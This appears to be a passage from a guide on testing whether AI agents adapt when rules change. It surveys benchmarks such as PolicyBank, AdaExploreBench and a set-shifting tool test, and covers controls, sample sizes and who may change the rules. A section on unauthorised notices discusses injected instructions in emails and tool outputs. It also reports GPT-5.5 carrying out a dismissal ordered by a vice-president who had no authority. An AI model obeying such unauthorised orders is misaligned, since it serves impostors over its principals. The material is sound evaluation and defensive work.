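Most auditors correct an answer key that contradicts the written policy. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the contradictory answers and tested whether an agent could learn the policy behind them from feedback.

Choi and colleagues distinguish between two policies, each of which permits or forbids an action in a given situation. The *specified policy* is the one in the documents the agent receives, and the *required policy* is the one the organisation actually wants. A *policy gap* is the set of situations and actions on which the two disagree. Choi and colleagues study agents that follow the written rule faithfully but act wrongly because of a gap. In the refund office, the written and executable rules should leave no gap.

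They looked for tasks that four leading models consistently failed, and traced ten of the failures to gaps of three kinds.

| Kind of gap | Written policy | What the answer key requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Travel insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons | Cancellation for other reasons too, such as a work conflict |
| Missing exception | A customer can exchange an item only for a different option of the same product | An identical replacement for a broken chair |
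| False dependency | A customer with a delayed flight can get a certificate if they want to change or cancel the booking | A certificate for eligible customers who keep the booking |

To test whether a correction carries over, Choi and colleagues wrote three related tasks for each of the ten original tasks. One simplifies the original, one changes the customer or product, and one adds a complication. For example, in an original task about a delayed flight, the agent should offer $50. In one related task, a different customer with three passengers should get $150. In another, the customer has forgotten the booking number and gives the wrong number of passengers.

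PolicyBank, the memory system built for these tasks, first turns the policy into short entries, each covering one thing a tool can do, such as cancelling an insured booking. Each entry lists when it applies, what to verify, who is eligible and what to do. The agent looks up entries during the conversation. Afterwards, a second model reads the log and a developer's feedback, then adds an entry, revises one or leaves the memory unchanged.

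The related tasks immediately follow the original task, so they measure whether the agent can apply a fresh correction, not whether it remembers one for long. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro on the 21 related airline tasks.

| What the agent had | Average chance of success on one attempt | Average chance of success on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 1% | 0% |
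| PolicyBank with pass-or-fail feedback | 31% | 0% |
| PolicyBank with feedback and an explanation | 74% | 48% |
| Clarification written by a person | 90% | 87% |

PolicyBank closed up to 82% of the gap to the human reference, but this headline figure measures success on a single attempt ((74 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 82%). For success on all four attempts, PolicyBank closed 55% of the gap (48/87). The paper gives a human reference only for Gemini on the airline tasks. PolicyBank also helped in the other three combinations of model and domain. For example, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's success on a single attempt at the airline tasks from 30% to 72%.

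The explanations gave the agent much of what it needed to learn. For example, one piece of feedback was that compensation should be offered whether or not the customer wants to change the booking, which is almost the missing rule itself. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can record a correction and apply it to new customers, but it is weaker evidence that an agent can work out an unstated rule for itself.

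### Is the answer key simply wrong?

One objection to PolicyBank is that it rewards an agent for agreeing with mistakes. Cuadron and colleagues examined some of the same contradictions and called the answer key incorrect. In their corrected version, a customer cannot exchange an item for an identical one, and a customer who keeps a delayed booking gets no certificate. An agent that follows the written policy would therefore be marked right in one version of the benchmark and wrong in the other.

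Choi and colleagues accept that such contradictions would normally be annotation errors to correct. They reuse the contradictions because written policies in real organisations also lag behind what the organisation wants. They treat the answer key as a record of what the benchmark's developers intended, and word each clarification to fit the policy's general purpose. This is plausible for the broken chair, since few shops would make the customer choose a different model.

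But the answer key is their main evidence of intent, and it contains plain mistakes. In one of the ten original tasks, the agent has to tell a customer the total cost of their other flights, which the key gives as $1,628. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tool-calling tests with the same title as the paper by Koren and colleagues, reports that the two remaining bookings cost $402 and $306, or $708 in total. A contradiction between the key and the policy could also be a mistake in the key.

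The insurance gap is also doubtful because Choi and colleagues describe the required rule in two ways. They say in one passage that the insurance extends to "legitimate unforeseen circumstances" and in another that it covers customers "as long as they state a reason". A customer who has changed their mind would qualify under the second wording but probably not under the first, so the human reference leaves two defensible answers for that case.

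The objection refutes the claim that the agent discovered what the organisation really wanted. It is a weaker objection to the finding that corrections carry over, because an agent can learn and apply a consistent rule even if the rule began as a mistake.

A designer can run the same kind of test without a doubtful answer key by writing the required policy in full, having reviewers approve it, and then removing or altering one clause in the agent's copy. The approved policy justifies every answer before any agent starts work. Cases that the agent decides before it receives any evidence that its copy is wrong should not count as failures to adapt, because it could only have been expected to follow the policy it was given.

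## Deciding what the agent is told and what it must find out

An agent that pays a refund at 20 days under a 14-day limit may have read the new limit and ignored it, or it may have had no way to know the limit had fallen. The payment is wrong in both cases, but the agent failed to adapt only in the first. The designer therefore has to decide what the agent learns about the change, from whom, and how soon.

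### Four information conditions

| Condition | What the agent gets | What a refund at 20 days then means |
|---|---|---|
| The new rule is stated | A notice at request 41 that the limit is now 14 days | It had the new rule and did not apply it |
| The new rule can be looked up | No notice, but the policy tool returns the 14-day text from request 41 | It did not check, or it checked and did not apply what it read |
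| The agent is warned | A sentence at the start that the limit may change | It did not find the change, although it had reason to look |
| The agent is told nothing | Only the outcomes of its decisions | It missed or misread the evidence, if there was any |

In the last two conditions, the agent has to infer the limit from outcomes, so the written policy cannot contain a number. If the policy still gave 30 days while the checker applied 14, an agent that paid at 20 days would be following its instructions. The designer can instead write "the office's current limit" in the policy and have an auditor mark decisions right or wrong from the first request.

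Errors are easiest to interpret when the agent has received the new rule, but they can still be frequent if it has many rules to keep track of. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 307 household tasks, such as removing the wrinkles from a suit. Each task had about 40 hidden constraints, for example that there is no iron at home, and a simulated user revealed a constraint only when the agent's plan broke it. The models broke already revealed constraints an average of 0.8 times per task. About 18% of tasks ended early because the agent kept breaking revealed constraints without uncovering new ones. A single refund limit is much easier to remember, so these rates don't apply to the office.

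An agent that can look up the rule risks breaking it if it works from a stored copy. In one experiment in *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), a system that acted on a cached policy violated the current policy in 50% of evaluations. The opening instructions should tell the agent to apply the policy in force on the day of each request. Otherwise, an agent that read the policy once and had no reason to expect a new one has arguably done what the office asked.

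An agent can find out some things only by asking a person. In *τ^τ-bench*, a successor to *τ-bench*, a coding agent has to build a customer-service agent for a business, and in some tasks a simulated client holds requirements that appear in none of the documents. Each requirement has an identifier, so the test can record which ones the coding agent obtained by asking. The agents communicated very little with the client. The best configuration passed 23.9% of the final evaluation, compared with 82.2% for an expert-written reference. Asking too little was only one of several causes of this gap. If only the supervisor in the refund office knows the new limit, the test should likewise log whether the agent asked.

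Running the same tasks under two conditions separates finding a change from coping with it. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, did this with command-line tasks. They altered the computer on which the agent worked so that a previously successful strategy failed, for instance by making a folder read-only, and kept the goal and the grading the same. Each agent attempted the original task, the altered task without notice, and the altered task with a description of the change but no advice on how to respond. The share of the loss that the notice restores is

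share restored = (score with notice − score without notice) / (score on original task − score without notice)

Suppose a refund agent handles 18 requests made at 15 to 30 days. It decides all 18 correctly when the limit stays at 30 days, 6 when the limit changes without notice, and 15 when it is told about the change. Telling the agent restores 9 of the 12 lost answers, or 75%. Most of its errors after the unannounced change therefore come from failing to find the new rule, and the rest from failing to apply it even when told.

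On 140 tasks, the average success of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% when the rules changed without notice. Giving notice recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Even without notice, agents often saw that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok 4.20 in only 47.1%.

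The comparison probably favours GPT-5.5, because the team built the changes from that model's successful attempts, kept only the altered tasks it could solve, and used it to label the stages of each attempt. Because the changes were in place from the start of each attempt, the agents had to abandon an assumption they brought with them, which may be easier or harder than abandoning a routine they have just learned.

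### When an error counts as a failure to adapt

An error is a failure to adapt only if the evidence the agent has seen so far distinguishes the new rule from the old one. A notice provides that evidence immediately. An agent that has to infer the limit must first see a diagnostic case, and those arrive by chance. In the refund office, 30% of requests after the change are diagnostic, so the chance of seeing none in the first *k* requests is 0.7^*k*, or 17% for five requests and 4% for nine. An agent that still believes in the 30-day limit after request 45 may have seen nothing that contradicts it.

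To have a 95% chance of getting at least one diagnostic case, the agent needs 4 requests if the limit falls to 7 days, 9 if it falls to 14, and 17 if it falls to 21. If only 5% of requests were diagnostic, it would need 59, almost all the requests it receives after the change.

The agent can't learn even from a diagnostic case without feedback. The payment tool carries out forbidden payments without a warning, so the agent needs another way to learn of its mistakes, such as an auditor's mark. If the auditor reviews one decision in five at random, only 6% of requests are both diagnostic and reviewed. The agent then needs 49 requests for a 95% chance of feedback on at least one diagnostic case, compared with 9 if every decision were reviewed. The reviews also have to cover refusals. If the limit rose from 14 days to 30 and the auditor reviewed only payments, an agent that kept refusing requests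 at 20 days would never find out that it was wrong.

One correction seldom reveals the whole rule. Suppose the auditor marks a payment at 20 days as wrong. The agent can infer that the limit is now below 20 days, but it could be 19 or 7. If the agent next pays at 22 days, it has ignored the correction. A payment at 17 days may also break the new limit, but the agent could not have known that from the correction alone. A program can score every case this way. It lists the limits that fit all the feedback since the change, and counts an error as a failure only if every limit on the list forbids the payment.

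Feedback doesn't help an agent if it looks the same whatever has happened. *SilentProbe* (Li and Guo, 2026) studied online services that return a normal-looking reply both when a search finds nothing and when the server could not interpret the search. When the server could not interpret the search, the twelve models tested detected the failure in only 12% of cases, and in 41% they wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find. When the documentation only gave examples of the permitted search terms, the models got the terms wrong in all 88 attempts. When it listed the terms in machine-readable form, they got them right in all 89 attempts. The models had failed because they lacked information, but a score based only on the first set of attempts would have suggested that they lacked ability. A tool that becomes less reliable without any visible sign raises a similar problem and needs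 its own control.

### AdaExploreBench and its hidden rules

*AdaExploreBench*, the October 2026 benchmark in which DeepSeek's model led only while the rule stayed fixed, makes agents discover both the rule and the change to it. Wang and colleagues built 256 episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each episode, the agent decides 96 cases in 12 batches of eight. Each case lists eight measurements, only three of which matter, and the agent chooses among four actions, ordered from the weakest intervention to the strongest. The hidden rule combines the three measurements in one of four ways: it adds them up, requires all of them, accepts any one of them, or checks them in order of priority.

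Before each batch, the agent may design up to 16 trial cases, or *probes*, and see what each of the four actions would earn on them. Probes are optional and free. After each batch, the agent learns what its choices earned. The environment then deletes the batch's cases and choices from the agent's history and keeps only the earnings, so the agent can get lasting evidence about the rule only by probing.

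The rule changes after batch 5, 6 or 7, when one factor is replaced and another is reversed. In a factory scheduling episode, the first rule favours stronger action when more labour remains on an order, when output on the production line is falling, and when a machine will take longer to recover. After the change, forecast machine downtime replaces recovery time, and stronger action is right when output is rising.

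Wang and colleagues describe the change as unannounced, but they tell every agent in its instructions that the rule "may or may not change" and that a change can only follow a completed batch. They also tell agents that a marked fall in earnings may mean the rule has changed. The benchmark therefore tests agents that have received a generous warning. It has no matching runs without the warning, so it cannot show how much the warning helped.

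The main score, *calibrated accuracy*, gives partial credit for near misses. For each case, the program computes

credit = (earnings of the chosen action − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

and then rescales the average credit against that of random choices:

calibrated accuracy = (average credit − average credit of random choices) / (1 − average credit of random choices)

In one scheduling case, the four actions earn 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33. The second action gets full credit and the first gets 0.57, while a random choice would average 0.40. An agent that always chose the first action in a set of such cases would score 28%.

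The table gives the calibrated accuracy of all eight models in the main setting, and of seven in two variants. It also shows the number of different probes per episode in the main setting, and a score out of 100 for how accurately a model identifies what changed through its reports of the rule before the change and at the end.

| Model | Main setting | No rule change | Forced probing | Probes per episode | Change identified |
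|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | not run | not run | 88 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 54.0% | 99 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 53.3% | 113 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 38.7% | 42 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 32.3% | 23 | 10 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 22.0% | 13 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 14.3% | 8 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 5 | 6 |

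The headline gain of 6.2 points without a rule change is an average over six models. It leaves out Qwen3.5-9B, which barely gained, and the average over all seven models in that variant is 5.3 points. Both figures understate the immediate effect of the change because they cover whole episodes, and about half of each episode comes before the change. In the first batch after the change, the six models that had risen clearly above random choice lost 26.9 points on average. They recovered only partly, and over the last two batches they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their own levels before the change.

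A shortage of diagnostic cases does not explain these losses. Wang and colleagues selected the later cases so that the change altered the best action in about half of them. If the cases were independent, a batch of eight would lack a diagnostic case only 0.4% of the time.

The first batch is still weak evidence of a failure to adapt, because the agent submits all eight choices before it sees any earnings, so an agent that did not probe could not have known that the rule had changed. A careful agent might have repeated some old probes before every batch, though, since they were free and the warning gave it a reason to check. The shortfall in the last two batches is better evidence, because by then each agent had received feedback on several batches and several more chances to probe.

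In the scheduling episode, GPT-6 Sol made a mistake that its own evidence should have prevented. After the change, it ran two probes that differed only in whether output was falling or rising. The stronger of the two middle actions earned more when output was rising, which was enough to reveal the reversal. GPT-6 Sol correctly identified the new factor but still treated falling output as the reason for stronger action. In a case with sharply falling output, it then chose the strongest of the four actions, which earned the least.

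Across all models, the agents identified 33.5% of the additions and removals of factors but only 10.8% of the reversals. In 36.3% of episodes, they described the rule the same way at the end as before the change. Reversals may be harder partly because they can contradict common sense. Three people who reviewed 40 of the episodes rated 94% of the replacements plausible but only 78% of the reversals.

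More probing did not solve the problem. When the team required probes before every batch, the average number of different probes per episode rose from about 43 to 63 across seven models. Calibrated accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points, which could be due to chance, and GPT-6 Sol lost 7.9 points. Over the same six models as the headline gain, the average fall was 2.0 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents chose uninformative probes, but they did not measure probe quality directly.

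Keeping past cases and choices in the agents' history helped much more, with an average gain of 10.3 points across the seven models. Most offices keep such records, so the main setting is harder in this respect than the work it represents. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which lost 3.9 points and probed far less with the full history. It may have relied on cases decided under the old rule.

The separate reports are useful because agents rarely volunteer that they have noticed a conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three open models on conflicts between a user's remembered preference and a written procedure. In 876 of the 887 runs that a model resolved by calling a tool, it produced no text. A designer therefore cannot assume that a silent agent missed the change. Wang and colleagues ask the agent to describe the rule just before the change and at the end, then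 remove each question and answer from its history so that the exchange does not prompt it to look for a change.

### What a warning adds

A warning doesn't tell the agent what the new rule is, but it changes how much evidence a reasonable agent needs before it abandons the old one. Suppose the refund office's auditor makes a mistake in one review out of ten. A "wrong" mark on a payment at 20 days is then nine times as likely if the limit has fallen below 20 days as if it is still 30. The table shows how likely the agent should think a change is after each such mark.

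| Agent's initial estimate that the limit has changed | After one mark | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no warning) | 8% | 45% | 88% |
| 50% (strong warning) | 90% | 99% | over 99% |

An agent that gets no warning could reasonably attribute the first two marks to auditor error, while one that gets a strong warning should switch after the first mark. The designer has to allow for this difference when deciding how many corrections an agent may receive before further errors count against it.

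*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how adding one sentence to Claude Opus 5.5's instructions affected a simulated robot arm's success rate. A fast control program moved the arm, while Claude watched at intervals and advised it. An unknown bias pushed every movement off course, and after 100 steps the bias reversed direction. The arm completed 9% of its tasks without advice and 51% with advice under the standard instructions. The team then added a sentence saying that the bias may change and asking for the most recent one, and success rose to 71%. With that sentence, Claude reported the new bias at its first consultation after the reversal instead of its second.

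When there was no bias to correct, the sentence lowered success only slightly, from 91% to 89%, or one episode in 45. A warning could still cause false alarms in other settings, so a test needs runs in which the agent is warned but nothing changes.

The 20-point gain probably overstates the effect of a bare warning. The standard instructions had described the possible bias as "constant", so the new sentence corrected a misleading statement as well as adding a warning. It also told Claude what to do by asking for the latest bias. A designer who wants to measure the effect of the warning alone should start from instructions that don't imply whether the rule is stable, then add only that it may change.

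### Who may change the rules

A notice is good evidence of a new rule only if it comes from someone with the authority to change the rules. If a customer writes that the refund limit is now 60 days and the agent starts paying refunds at 45 days, the customer has misled it. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a framework for high-risk automated systems, separates the authority to change rules from the authority to decide under the rules in force. A supervisor in the refund office might be able to approve one refund at 20 days but not to restore the 30-day limit. If the agent then pays every customer at 20 days, it has mistaken an exception for a rule change.

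Developers already want their models to weigh instructions by source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that gives every instruction a level of authority and uses those levels to settle conflicts. The April 2025 version of that specification includes OpenAI rules that neither developers nor users can override (OpenAI, 2025). The first version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, treated instructions inside file attachments and tool outputs as information rather than orders. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* similarly names the "principals" whom Claude should help: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users.

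How a notice reaches the agent can therefore affect the result. If the 14-day limit appears in an email that the agent opens with a tool, the agent may be right not to obey it, but the email should prompt it to check the official policy. A test that scored this caution as a failure to adapt would favour agents that believe whatever they read. Choi and colleagues avoid the question in their work on policy feedback by assuming that all corrections come from a trusted developer.

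The opening instructions of a rule-change test can tell the agent who may change the rules and how to confirm a change. For instance, they might state that only the head of customer service may change the refund rules, and that every valid change appears in a policy register with a version number and an effective date. The agent can then check any notice against the register instead of judging its tone or wording. This also gives every model the same way to tell whether a change is valid, even if their developers trained them to treat sources differently.

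Under the more elaborate procedure in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a change that lets agents do more needs a named proposer and two signatures before it takes effect. One person can restrict agents immediately and give notice afterwards, on the grounds that refusing by default creates no new security risk. In a refund office, though, a wrongful refusal costs a customer money. A cut in the refund window from 30 days to 14 would also bind the agent before it was told, so any errors it made in between should not count against it.

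The same procedure gives a restored rule a new version number, even if its text is identical to an earlier version. If the 30-day limit returned after the 14-day one, it would be version 3. The agent could then tell a return to the old limit from an outdated notice that someone had sent again.

To measure whether agents can tell valid notices from invalid ones, a designer can include runs in which someone without authority announces a change, using the same wording and layout as a real notice. The designer then needs to report both the share of authorised notices that the agent followed and the share of unauthorised ones that it declined. An agent that obeys every notice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one that ignores every notice scores the reverse. Agents may well do badly on the second measure, since GPT-5.5 carried out a dismissal ordered by a vice-president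 who had no power to authorise it.

The agent also needs an acceptable option when it cannot confirm which rule is in force. In the credit deployment where agents kept applying a withdrawn policy, Guda and colleagues describe sending affected cases to a human reviewer instead of deciding them under the old version. The refund office test could accept "pass to the supervisor" as correct while the policy register is unavailable. Once the register is back and shows the 14-day limit, the same answer should count as an error. Otherwise, an agent could pass the test by referring every difficult request to the supervisor.

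## Running controls that isolate the effect of a change

Suppose a refund agent decides all 12 diagnostic requests correctly while the limit is 30 days, but only 9 of 18 after the limit falls to 14 days. The new limit may have caused the drop, but the agent may also have lost track of its instructions as the conversation grew, the later requests may have been harder, or the drop may be due to chance. To test these explanations, a designer needs a *no-change control*, a matched run that is identical except that the rule stays the same.

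### Branching from a shared history

The most exact control splits one run in two, as a designer can do with a simulated town just before a new law takes effect. In the refund office, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the agent through requests 1 to 40 under the 30-day limit. Then save its context and memory, the office's records, and the state of the simulated customers.
2. Start two copies from that point. Lower the limit to 14 days in one copy and leave it at 30 in the other.
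3. Give both copies the same 60 requests in the same order, and match anything that comes with the change. If one copy gets a notice of the new limit, the other gets a notice of the same length confirming the old one.
4. Repeat the runs with the two limits in the opposite order, and with the 14-day limit throughout.
5. Repeat everything with new customers and a new history.

At each request, the two copies have handled the same number of customers and face the same next customer, so neither the length of the run nor the choice of customers can explain a consistent difference between them. Wang and colleagues ran a fixed-rule condition on *AdaExploreBench* for the same purpose.

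The fourth step is needed because one rule may be harder to apply than the other. Lowering the limit turns 18 refunds into refusals. An agent that tends to give customers what they ask for would make mistakes under a 14-day limit even if it had never worked under a different one. The invented scores below show how the extra runs separate this difficulty from the effect of the change.

| Limit for requests 1–40 | Limit for requests 41–100 | Correct on the 18 later requests at 15 to 30 days |
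|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 17 |
| 30 days | 14 days | 9 |
| 14 days | 14 days | 13 |
| 14 days | 30 days | 15 |

Of the eight-answer drop between the first two runs, four answers were lost because the agent had worked under the old limit. The other four were lost because of the 14-day limit itself, since the agent gets only 13 right when that limit has applied all along. Without the third run, a designer would attribute all eight to the change. When the limit changes in the opposite direction, the agent gets two fewer answers right (15 against 17), so the average loss from a change is three.

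### How many runs to repeat

Because agents' answers vary from run to run, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about 9 runs per agent to detect an improvement of two percentage points, and 36 to detect one point. These figures fit a standard rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level:

runs per condition ≈ 16 × (*s* / *d*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the score across runs, and *d* is the difference to detect. The recommendation corresponds to an *s* of about 1.5 points, which is low because each score averages over hundreds of tasks. With 18 diagnostic cases and an *s* of 12 points, detecting a 20-point drop takes 6 runs per branch, and detecting a 10-point drop takes 23.

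Scores vary even more when agents either work out the new rule or miss it completely. If half the runs score near 0% and half near 100%, *s* is about 50 points, and detecting a 20-point drop takes 100 runs per branch.

Branching reduces these numbers because each changed run is paired with an unchanged run that has the same history. If paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the designer needs half as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, also uses paired-comparison statistics and recommends several runs per task. But each pair needs its own history, because twenty branches from a single saved session only show how the agent behaves after that session, which may have been unusual.

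### Card sorting with people and language models

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists developed in the 1940s, is the classic test of adaptation to an unannounced change. The participant matches a series of cards to four key cards. The symbols on the cards differ in colour, shape and number, and only one of these attributes counts at any time. The tester says only whether each match is right. After a run of correct matches, the tester switches to another attribute without saying so.

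A *perseverative error* is a wrong match that follows the previous rule. Even a perfect player makes one at each switch, because the player learns that the rule has changed only from the first "wrong". Two attributes then remain, and the player picks the wrong one half the time. If every card separates the three rules, efficient play produces about twice as many perseverative errors as other errors after a switch. A high proportion of perseverative errors is not by itself a sign of rigidity, so their number per switch matters more.

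Researchers have given the test to language models several times, with mixed results. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, April 2025) reported that six open models, answering without step-by-step reasoning, were right on 27% to 44% of cards, while people usually get 70% to 80% right. Four of the six models followed the previous rule more often than the current one.

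Accuracy also fell as the dialogue grew. Later cards came after more rule changes and more conversation, so either could have caused the decline. The same models showed no significant decline over 168 questions in a word-memory test, which suggests that conversation length alone may not be the cause, although a different task is a weak control.

Hao, Alexandre and Yu reported a much more favourable result in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (May 2025). They tested three models with and without step-by-step reasoning, ten times in each format. The table shows the average number of rules each model completed in 64 cards. Thirty people averaged 4.7.

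| Model | Direct answer, images | Direct answer, text | Reasoning, images | Reasoning, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

A reworded version about alien planetary systems gave similar results, so the models were probably not just recalling a famous test. A designer also has to check that an agent learned the first rule, because an agent that never learned it can make few perseverative errors without being flexible. Claude made 15.9 perseverative errors when it answered directly from text but only 3.1 when it answered directly from images, where it rarely learned a rule at all and so had little to persist with.

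*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) compared five models with 120 people. Four models made more correct matches than people did, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, did about as well as people. Most of those four models' errors were perseverative, while most of the people's errors were not. Given how a perfect player behaves, this pattern fits efficient play by the models and careless slips by people better than it fits rigidity in the models. The instructions told both groups that the rule could change, but not when.

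The most recent of these results, from March 2026, come from text and image versions of the test. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, scored ten models by how quickly they settled on each rule. On the easier text version, eight models scored between 0.76 and 0.85, close to the 0.82 for 11 people. With images, Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The rule switched in the same way in both formats, so the model probably had trouble reading the cards. Adding a fourth attribute, background colour, lowered GLM 4.5V's text score from 0.77 to 0.31. A designer who made the cases harder while changing the rule could easily mistake such a drop for a failure to adapt.

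### A set-shifting test for agents

Card sorting tests a model's answers to a puzzle, while an agent uses tools and builds up a long record of its actions. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the card-sorting idea to agents. Psychologists use *set-shifting* to mean moving from one rule or routine to another.

In the main experiment, the agent arranges meetings. It has three groups (A, B and C) of five tools for finding a free slot. All 15 tools take the same inputs and do the same job, but have different names and descriptions. At any time, the tools in one group work and those in the other two return a failure message with no explanation. The agent can discover which group works only by calling the tools, because its instructions and the tool descriptions stay the same when the working group changes.

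The schedule branches like this:

- Group A works for turns 1 to 15, and group B for turns 16 to 40.
- After turn 40, Ye saves the session and continues it in three branches. Group A works again in one, group B goes on working in the second, and group C works for the first time in the third.
- After turn 65, the first and third branches each split in three again, into a return to an earlier group, a move to another group, and no change.

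This gives nine endpoints, three at turn 65 and six at turn 90. Ye ran the whole tree 16 times for each of four models and varied the order of the tools from run to run. The statistical tests treat each shared history as one observation, because branches from the same history are not independent.

Set-shifting accuracy measures how consistently the agent calls the working group. For each period after a change or branch point, Ye computes

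*s* = calls to the working group / calls to all three groups

and then multiplies the values of *s* for all the periods on the path. Because scores that multiply across changes fall as the path gets longer, Ye compares models only at the same endpoint. A separate completion rate counts the turns in which the agent called at least one working slot tool, used the required supporting tools and took no forbidden action, such as sending an email without permission.

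An agent that calls one working tool and one failing tool on every turn has *s* = 0.5. After two periods, its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if it completed every task.

### GPT-5.5 and the no-change branch

The table shows the results at turn 65, with accuracy first and the completion rate in brackets.

| Model | Return to group A | No change (group B) | New group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.27 (100%) | 0.28 (98%) | 0.14 (87%) |
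| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.41 (75%) | 0.82 (94%) | 0.38 (66%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.45 (74%) | 0.64 (80%) | 0.15 (39%) |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.31 (99%) | 0.22 (100%) | 0.06 (60%) |

The return to group A made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's score, since the model also scored 0.28 in the control (middle column), where nothing changed. Without that control, GPT-5.5 would look like the worst of the four at returning to group A. It completed nearly every task in both branches, and about half of its slot-finding calls went to the working group in each. Its score was low because it made extra calls to the other groups, whether or not there had been a change.

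DeepSeek's model had a higher score than GPT-5.5 after the return, but the change reduced its performance much more. Its accuracy was 0.41 lower than in its own control (*p* = 0.0006), and its completion rate was 19 points lower. For a service where missed tasks do much more harm than extra calls, GPT-5.5 would be the better choice despite its lower accuracy. The move to a new group was harder for every model, including GPT-5.5, whose completion rate was 11 points lower than in the control.

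GPT-5.5's good result after the return is still weak evidence that it can abandon a routine, because in most runs it had not settled on a single group. Ye counted a run as settled on group B if at least 80% of the model's slot-finding calls went to that group over turns 36 to 40. Only 2 of GPT-5.5's 16 runs were settled, compared with 12 for DeepSeek. In DeepSeek's settled runs, whenever the model missed the new group C, it went back to group B, which is the perseverative error of the card-sorting test.

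Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.5 avoided the tools in group C because of their names. Ye checked this by rotating the groups so that each filled a different role in the schedule. The group that took group C's role still got the lowest share of calls, 29% compared with 25% originally, though the check used only four runs. Reversing the order of the limits serves the same purpose for the refund office.

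The extra calls also depended on how Ye described the tools. In a separate experiment with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups on every turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but an average of only 1.15 groups when the descriptions presented them as rival providers of the same report. Calling several tools may therefore be a reasonable response to uncertainty about what each one is for.

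### Does an added instruction reveal an ability or supply the answer?

Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded, switch to another group as soon as one failed, and avoid mixing groups in the same turn. The table gives mean accuracy over all nine endpoints, from 16 runs per model without the instruction and 8 with it.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
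|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The instruction arguably revealed an ability. It left out which group worked and when that would change, so the agent still had to notice a failure and search for a replacement. The two models that barely improved received the same instruction, which suggests that following it takes some skill. When group C was the working group, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek missed it entirely in 18% and 36% of turns without the instruction, and in none with it.

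But the instruction also contained much of the answer. "Stay after a success, switch after a failure" is close to the best possible strategy for this test, and the test should measure, among other things, whether an agent can work that strategy out. The ban on mixing groups forbids exactly what the accuracy score penalises. Much of GPT-5.5's gain probably came from that ban, since the model was already completing most tasks without it.

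The result for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek therefore supports the claim that they can follow a switching strategy when given one, but it doesn't show that they would adopt it unprompted. Better information about the failures made little difference to GPT-5.5. On a path with three changes, its accuracy was 0.06 with the bare failure message and 0.05 when Ye replaced that message with one saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable, though the second condition had only five runs.

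A designer could learn more by testing the parts of the instruction separately, with one set of runs including only the advice to switch and another only the ban on mixing. Adding tools that sometimes fail by chance, as Ye suggests, would also help. If the working group failed on one call in ten, an agent that switched after every failure would keep leaving a group that still worked, while an agent that understood the situation would wait for more evidence.

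The instruction also affects comparisons between studies. The card-sorting prompt that Haznitrama and colleagues used told models to keep sorting by the same attribute until they got an answer wrong, and said that a wrong answer might mean the rule had changed. Their high text scores are therefore more comparable with Ye's results with the instruction than with those without it. In the refund office, "check the policy register before every decision" would have a similar effect. An employer who plans to use that sentence should include it in both the rule-change test and the no-change control, and quote it when reporting the results.

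### Matching the length of the conversation

When a test cannot branch from a saved session, a designer can build a control of the same length. Zhang, Cao and colleagues did this in *When Users Change Their Minds* (September 2026). They turned 125 tasks in programming, mathematics, database queries and other fields into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. For example, the user might ask for a program in one language and later choose another. At the end, the agent has to satisfy only the requirements that the user hasn't replaced or withdrawn.

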